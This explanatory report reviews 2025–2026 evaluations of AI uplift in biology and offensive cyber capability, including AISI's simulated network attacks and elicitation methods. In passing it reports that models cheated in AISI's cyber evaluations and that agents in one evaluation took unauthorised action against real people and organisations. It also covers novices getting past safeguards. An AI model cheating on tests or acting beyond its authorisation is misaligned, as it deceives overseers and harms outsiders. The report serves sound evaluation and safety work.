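| 50% | 82% | 74–89% |

AISI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of participants alongside the result. The help could have made a rare success occasional, or raised an even chance of success to near certainty. The difference matters to anyone deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be.

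Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI or the biosecurity group SecureBio, ran a broader study, also without any laboratory work. They gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the study had expert scores.

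The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently ignoring good answers or failing to ask for them. It also means that some of the novices' success against experts came from the models' own ability. The experiment would then partly repeat the finding that models answer such questions better than experts, and add that a beginner can get many of the answers from them. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

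The study was small for the number of things it measured. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, sometimes with a model and sometimes without one. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. Most of the first group earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as a protection against cheating, since it left nothing to gain from cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to ask.

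Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons, and that the notable uplift it found contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. They describe earlier uplift studies in general as very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

The research group Active Site tested whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the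 process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models had no significant effect on this measure or on any single task, although the group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Refusals are unlikely to explain the poor overall result, because the developers' safety filters were off.

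So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they estimate that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled results from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

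The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the central tasks by 4.7, as they did for writing a feasible protocol in AISI's study, about 25% of the group with models should have finished. The upper end of the trial's interval for that outcome is only about 17%. The comparison is rough because the people, tasks and perhaps models differed, but it suggests that much of the advantage in writing protocols didn't carry over to lab work.

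To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial can't show whether they would. For a patient and determined person, that question is more important than whether they finish in eight.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people without models became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had. Those who used models more did not do better at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, says that novices in its internal laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a comparison group,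 that pattern could mean that the keenest participants asked more questions.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The null result had two obvious explanations. One was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better models would make little difference. The other was that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found evidence for the second. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials, which needed only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models chose correctly and only 12 then succeeded, so about four out of five seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, some right and some wrong, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. In the new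 count, only 29 people began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the apparent rate.

Some of those who chose wrongly would no doubt have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% probably overestimates their manual skill. But much of what looked like clumsiness began with a wrong decision, and the models' bad advice probably contributed. The task involved assembling DNA, so this matches AISI's finding that models of the time struggled with plasmid design.

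Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, so the 2025 trial is a poor basis for reassurance about current models. But better advice on the old questions doesn't show that more people would succeed at the bench. The 2025 participants who had models also struggled to use the help available, and a newer model won't necessarily fix that.

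### A draft standard for uplift studies

The Active Site trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, and by then its models were out of date. New models also came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues let participants use them. It is also hard to keep AI out of the comparison group, which was meant to use the internet alone. Four people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and the organisers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. It is unclear what "the internet alone" should mean when most people no longer use the internet without AI.

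Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies about these and other difficulties. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, which would let testers repeat a study with a new model without redesigning everything.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose judging uplift studies by four kinds of validity already used in other experimental sciences, plus a principle about transparency and repeatability. The four kinds concern whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the AI model caused it, whether the tasks measure the ability of interest, and whether the result would hold for other people and places. Random assignment and blind assessment make the Active Site trial strong on causation,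 but so few people finished that it is weak at ruling out chance. It is also a limited model of real misuse. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier, but they could not ask another person for help.

CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), came out on 24 November 2026. The public can comment on it until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The final version could do a lot of good by getting testers to report the success rate without AI and the number of participants. Hong and colleagues report both, so readers can see that their null result rests on nine people who finished.

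## Cyber security: AISI's graded tasks and simulated company networks

In the biology studies, the model gave advice and a person did the laboratory work. In cyber security, a model can do the work itself by giving commands to computers and reading the replies, so AISI can let it attack a computer and record whether it gets in. The result doesn't depend on a person carrying out the model's advice successfully, but a simulated company network still differs from a real one.

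### Four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

| Level | The person AISI has in mind |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | Has worked in security for one to three years |
| Practitioner | Has three to ten years' experience, or specialises in one area |
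| Expert | Has at least ten years' experience and deep knowledge of several areas |

AISI did not measure people at these levels, so a model that completes half of the apprentice tasks isn't necessarily as good as an apprentice. An apprentice might complete 80% of them, or 30%.

Labels like these can also be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. The security company Irregular groups the challenges in one of its tests by predicted difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, also doing better on Hard than on Medium. The top label, Elite, did match what was difficult for the models, since neither solved any of those challenges. AISI's labels may be more accurate than Irregular's, but a model that completes an "expert" task can't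 necessarily do every task rated easier.

In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. An average of 50% could mean that a model reliably completes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. The second kind of model would be far more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

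A model that completes its first expert task is also still far from performing at expert level, but models closed much of that gap within months. Gentic.news reports that on AISI's expert-level puzzles in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the slightly older GPT-5.4 52.4%. The first two scores are too close to show which model is better. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take humans, was growing faster than before.

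### From isolated puzzles to cyber ranges

Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a short piece of hidden text that proves it got in. They are cheap to run and a computer can grade them, but each is a small, separate problem, while a real attack is a long chain of them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish, because public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and barely represented the monitoring a defender would have in place. AISI's ranges add a mixture of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

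Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model would finish with a probability of 0.9³², or about 3%. To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of nearly 98% per step. Models can retry a failed step, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they explain how a model can do well on puzzles and still fail to complete a range. Progress in ranges can also look sudden, because going from three completed runs in ten to six would only require the success rate per step to rise from about 96% to 98%.

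In 2025, models did poorly even on individual stages of an attack. AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one of its ranges, testing each stage separately. Models were getting better at the easiest stage but rarely completed the other two. A reader of AISI's December 2025 trends report could reasonably have concluded that models were still far from carrying out a whole attack.

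### The Last Ones

That conclusion held for about four months. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that a newer version of the model later succeeded in six. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts.

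GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. News reports disagree on whether it succeeded twice or three times in ten attempts, but the difference hardly matters with so few runs. Even the improvement from three successes in ten to six is uncertain, because a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The runs do establish that two companies' models could finish the attack.

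The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had deliberately left a route through it for the model to find. This ensured that someone with the right skills could complete the attack, which is not guaranteed on a real network. The result therefore left open whether a model could successfully attack a network whose designers had tried to keep it out.

### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges over the following months, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

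The designers followed many standard defensive practices and planted no route through the network. The models therefore had to find weaknesses that the designers had missed or had thought acceptable, and combine them into a complete attack.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The success rates come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

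| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so OpenAI went from a model that always failed to one that always succeeded within about four months. Part of that contrast may be due to the test conditions, since AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

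AISI also noted that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This is AISI's interpretation of the runs and is not quantified, but it is some evidence against the models merely trying a list of known methods. How a model succeeds matters as well as how often, because AISI had reported in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

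Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". When two models pass a test every time, they can no longer be compared by success rate, only by measures such as speed and cost. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

### What 12 out of 12 supports

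Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model always succeeds. Suppose its true success rate in the range is p and the runs are independent. The probability of twelve successes in a row is then p¹². The lowest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

This is a one-sided 95% lower bound. If the true rate were below 78%, a perfect run of twelve would happen less than one time in twenty. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs gives 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure, which is probably too harsh, lowers the bound to about 66%. The data therefore don't show that the newer model is more reliable, but they do suggest that it is faster, since its median time was little more than a third of the older model's.

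The 78% applies only to further runs in Zero Energy under the same conditions. AISI's usual margin of error depends on the number of tasks, and here there was only one. If all twelve runs exploited the same oversight by the designers, for example, fixing it might stop the model or only delay it, and we can't tell which from the twelve successes. Twelve different networks, attacked once each, would have been much better evidence about networks in general, but AISI would have had to build them.

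### How the test differed from a real attack

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test differed from an attack on a real company. Some made the test easier, others may have made it harder, and the effect of at least one depends on the attacker.

The most important limitation is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders or respond to them. AISI says the results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. Defenders would surely lower the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team a good deal of time to notice the attacker and cut off access, but would help much less at a company that doesn't check its alerts over the weekend.

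A misconfiguration by AISI also helped the models by giving them more initial access to the company's internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. The mistake matters only for judging attacks that start from outside, some of which would fail to get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the foothold helped.

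AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with an attack. An ordinary user of the public model would probably get a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI was testing what the model can do, whether or not it would normally refuse. The safeguards wouldn't protect a company from someone who had stolen the model, got past them or abused the special access that OpenAI gives to approved security professionals.

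The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this cuts both ways, since a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. The models also had no internet access, which probably made their task harder, because a real attacker could look things up. (Keeping the models offline is a sensible precaution. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, as AISI disclosed in 2026.)

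Finally, many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so a model might do better against one of them than it did in the test, even with some of the disadvantages above.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the models' ability but not for their success rate against real companies. With defenders present and no foothold, that rate could be well below 78%, and nobody has measured it.

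### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, before AISI had published anything about Zero Energy, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models no higher than High.

To reach that conclusion, OpenAI needed positive evidence that Astra met one of the two conditions in its definition: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

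OpenAI's evidence was mainly about the first. On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze. The drop suggests that the perfect score came partly from familiarity with the flaws, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. With only 20 flaws, the new score's margin of error is roughly 20 points either way.

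During the test that produced the lower score, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into complete attacks. These results are more persuasive than either benchmark score because the answers could not have been in the training data.

They don't settle whether Astra met the first condition as written, because the condition requires "many" targets and a browser and an operating system are only two. The condition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and *Path to Astra* doesn't specify how much the experts guided it. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reached a more restrained conclusion. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest test, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown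 flaws in widely used software. But Irregular said the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The two assessments may use "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have got more out of the model. In either case, OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating, because missing a real danger could have had severe consequences, far worse than the delay and inconvenience of a false alarm. A Critical rating also has some benefit for the company, since it advertises how powerful the model is.

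Zero Energy provided evidence for the second condition, which OpenAI's published evidence had hardly addressed. The models had a general goal and no planted route, and they completed the attack without help. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, specifically this condition. The remaining objection is again about the word "hardened". A network with good controls and no one monitoring it is harder to attack than most test environments, but a bank's security team might not call it hardened.

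AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its own Critical rating for the model on 17 November, and released the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted wider access for security work.

### The NCSC's response and the headlines

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, with a blog post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post is more cautious than its title. As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warns against taking the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards, but that such attacks would probably be detectable.

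This goes further than AISI's finding, since Zero Energy was not a sample of British companies and nobody was trying to detect attacks on it. But the inference is reasonable, because a model that can get through a network experts designed to be secure can presumably get through some carelessly designed ones. The NCSC has to advise organisations before better evidence exists, and it told them to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours and to regard any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

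Several newspapers and websites led with the speed of the attack. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, used the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. That would still be cheap for an attacker, so using the more representative median would have made the headline less striking but not changed the story much.

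The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl made a more serious mistake in its headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* ("ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it", 2026). The target was a simulation, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards in the public version. The headline also misleads by comparing the time people took to build a network with the time a model took to attack it, since building something usually takes longer than breaking it. A fair comparison would test skilled human attackers on the same network, from the same starting point, and record how many got through and how long they took. Without that comparison, the result shows that Astra can do something difficult, but not that it is better or faster than an expert.

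By contrast, *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) is a lively and accurate headline, as long as readers take "UK's" to mean AISI's.

Attackers outside the laboratory did not yet seem to be using abilities of this kind. A week before the Zero Energy results, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers often used cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to other models. AI made them faster and more persistent, and they did well against organisations that had neglected basic security.

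That may not last. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, an open equivalent of a model that OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026 would arrive in early 2027. The NCSC expects comparable models sometime that year. Anyone who downloads such a model will be able to remove its safeguards, as AISI did for its test.

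## How tools, prompts and computing budgets change a model's score

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but AISI accepts that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testers can measure how much such conditions matter by rerunning the tasks with the same model under different conditions. In published experiments of this kind, called elicitation experiments, scores have changed by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to 80 points.

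### Two weeks of work on a scaffold

For its December 2025 trends report, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for cyber security tasks. It rewrote the model's standing instructions, improved the tool the model used to run commands, and restructured the scaffold to help with longer tasks. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

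The success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points over AISI's previous best scaffold. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with a scaffold that AISI hadn't optimised. An attacker could therefore make more than seven attempts for the previous price of one.

AISI tried out its ideas on a separate "development set" of tasks. Suppose a team instead tries 50 prompts on the 40 tasks of its main test and keeps the prompt with the highest score. Part of that prompt's lead will come from luck, and part perhaps from hints that happen to suit those 40 tasks, so the lead will shrink on new ones. Tuning the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another avoids this problem. It is unclear whether AISI measured its ten-point gain this way. The chart's caption describes the development set as separate, but the main text reports the gain on the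 development set itself. If the main text is right, the gain on new tasks was probably smaller.

Scaffolds built by outside teams have made a bigger difference. On SWE-bench, a public test of fixing faults in real software, AISI found that in late 2024 the best of these scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. A new model in the basic scaffold usually did no better than the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold, so a good scaffold improved scores about as much as a new model did. The gap between the best scaffolds and the basic one has since narrowed. This may be because newer models need less help, but AISI can't rule out other explanations, such as scores approaching the test's maximum or scaffold builders not having caught up with the newest models.

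### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

Testers limit tokens to save money and keep tests comparable. They used to lose little information by doing this, because older models soon got stuck and made no further progress with more tokens. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models do keep making progress with more tokens.

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condensed the earlier parts of each attempt.

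The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and gained more from them than the older models did. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's success rates followed a rough rule, in which T is the number of tokens and a and b are constants:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂ T

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would require a total budget of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would require 200 million.

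At the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running 70 tasks ten times each would cost around $7,000 per model, which a government institute can afford for a model it is worried about. Cost becomes a constraint when testers want to keep doubling the limit.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $100 and four succeed, the cost per success is $25. This figure is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, because attempts that will fail anyway run for longer. The most economical budget is the one in between where the cost per success is lowest. That lowest figure is a good guide to what an attack would cost a criminal, but finding the limit of a model's ability takes a larger budget,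 since a hostile state would pay much more.

### Where extra tokens help and where they don't

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended AISI's work beyond cyber security. It ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public tests with the same scaffold and much larger budgets. The table shows average gains across the models, measured from the top of each test's usual range.

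| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

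The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. Results also varied widely between models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

The gains in software engineering are small partly because budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% for software engineering, but this is measured from a starting budget of one million tokens. Most of the improvement comes between one million tokens and the top of the usual budget range.

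On HealthBench, by contrast, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model can't easily check its medical advice. This explanation seems plausible, though McFadyen and colleagues note that the scaffold or the AI grader could also be limiting the scores.

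Scores also depended on the rules for resubmitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A person asking a hard question doesn't have the answer key, so these scores overstate how well models would do in ordinary use. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. Feedback is more realistic in cyber security, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

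### How a token limit slows apparent progress

Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take models more tokens. AISI found this by comparing the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with the time a skilled person needs. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These examples are rough, because token use rises faster in them than in the relationship AISI fitted to its data, where it grows no faster than human time.

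A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects estimates of the time horizon, which AISI defines here as the length of cyber task at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the most capable models in July 2026, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the larger budget, so progress looks faster when all models get more tokens. For example, if an older model's horizon rose from 30 to 90 minutes with the larger budget, progress from that model to the newest would be two doublings with the small budget (0.5 to 2 hours) and about 3.2 with the large one (1.5 to 14 hours), or 60% more in the same period.

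AISI found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time, based on AISI's chart, at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

The token budget doesn't account for all of the recent acceleration. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, also with 2.5 million tokens. A doubling time of 67 to 91 days, or two to three months, suggests faster progress over the latest year even with the same limit. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even that budget is too small to show their best performance.

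### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A change of scaffold can change a score by much more than AISI's ten points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out. It doesn't test expert skill, and its human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it led with a score of 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The organisation that owns the test published a score of 62.7% the same day.

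*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize, which owns the test, measured both scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which allows a fair comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal software and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and software condenses long histories. The higher score shows how well Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

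These are the best scores from each setup, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap is usually wider when both setups use the same setting. On "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other, and on "low" it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The higher-scoring setup also cost less at every setting, so the gain came from using computing power better rather than using more of it.

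The Next Web's headline is unfair to Astra, because the 62.7% also came from a harness. People who play these games remember their reasoning between moves, so the second setup is arguably closer to the conditions of the human baseline. The standard setup is still better for ranking models. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled, which is the right solution.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

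If a scaffold can matter this much, testers need a methodical way to look for a good one. AISI drew up a checklist for its own teams, which it summarised in July 2025 in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. In the order a tester would probably follow them, the main steps are:

1. Choose a baseline setup, so that there is something to measure an improvement against.
2. Decide which kind of analysis to use on the results.
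3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Keep the tasks used for tuning apart from the tasks used for the final score, and allow for differences between the two sets.
5. Improve the setup. Find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
6. Report the results in a standard format, including the ideas that didn't work.

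If a team tries 20 changes to a model's tools, prompts or computing budget and reports only the one that raised the score, readers can't judge how likely it is that the improvement was luck.

AISI regards the fifth step as partly a craft and expects its advice about it to change. Testers may also let a model produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

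METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, such as a broken tool, from "real" ones that reflect the model's ability. It says testers should work on both kinds using the development set. In the final test, they may still correct spurious failures, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or even by counting the attempt as a success, but they must let real failures stand. This prevents testers from fixing the model's real failures one by one during the final test, but it leaves them some discretion because they decide which failures are spurious.

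METR's advice is old for this field but apparently still in use. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, referred readers to METR's example protocol for questions about testing agents.

### One setup for all, or the best setup for each

Testers who want to rank models should normally give them all the same scaffold and budget. Otherwise one model may win because its testers worked harder. But no scaffold suits every model equally, as Astra's results show.

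To support claims about danger, testers should look for the best setup for each model rather than use a standard scaffold, because an attacker is free to do the same. AISI suggests matching the elicitation to the skills and resources of the kind of attacker in question.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and gave every model five attempts at each of its shorter tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Critics object that this setup underestimates open models, some of which use more tokens or cope badly with long histories. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding harder bugs, but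 that a good scaffold closed most of the gap.

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open models' maximum ability, because it made no specific effort to elicit their best performance. It also reports that each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI used 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks. The small token limit therefore probably didn't cause the underestimate on the shorter tasks, but the scaffold still could have. "Slightly" is a guess, since only an elicitation experiment could show how much the open models would gain.

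Better scaffolds might improve the closed models too, so the objection doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. But AISI wanted to know how long defenders have before comparable abilities become available without safeguards, and its setup was better suited to comparing models than to assessing that danger. Anyone who downloads an open model can spend months adapting it, so defenders should plan for having less than four to seven months.

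### What a report needs to disclose

Readers can use a score only if they know the conditions that produced it. A report should therefore give at least:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, and whether its safeguards were on
- the scaffold and tools, how much work went into adapting them to each model, and which tasks the testers used for that work
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money
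- the number of attempts, any feedback the model received, and which answer counted
- the scores at several budgets, or at least whether the score was still rising at the limit
- the share of failed attempts that ran out of budget.

The share of attempts that run out of tokens helps to separate inability from a tight limit. According to McFadyen and colleagues, when models got no feedback, about 34% of attempts at TerminalBench ran out of tokens, compared with 2% at Humanity's Last Exam. A larger budget is more likely to turn failures into successes on TerminalBench, although the gains on Humanity's Last Exam came from a budget that was already much larger than usual for that test.

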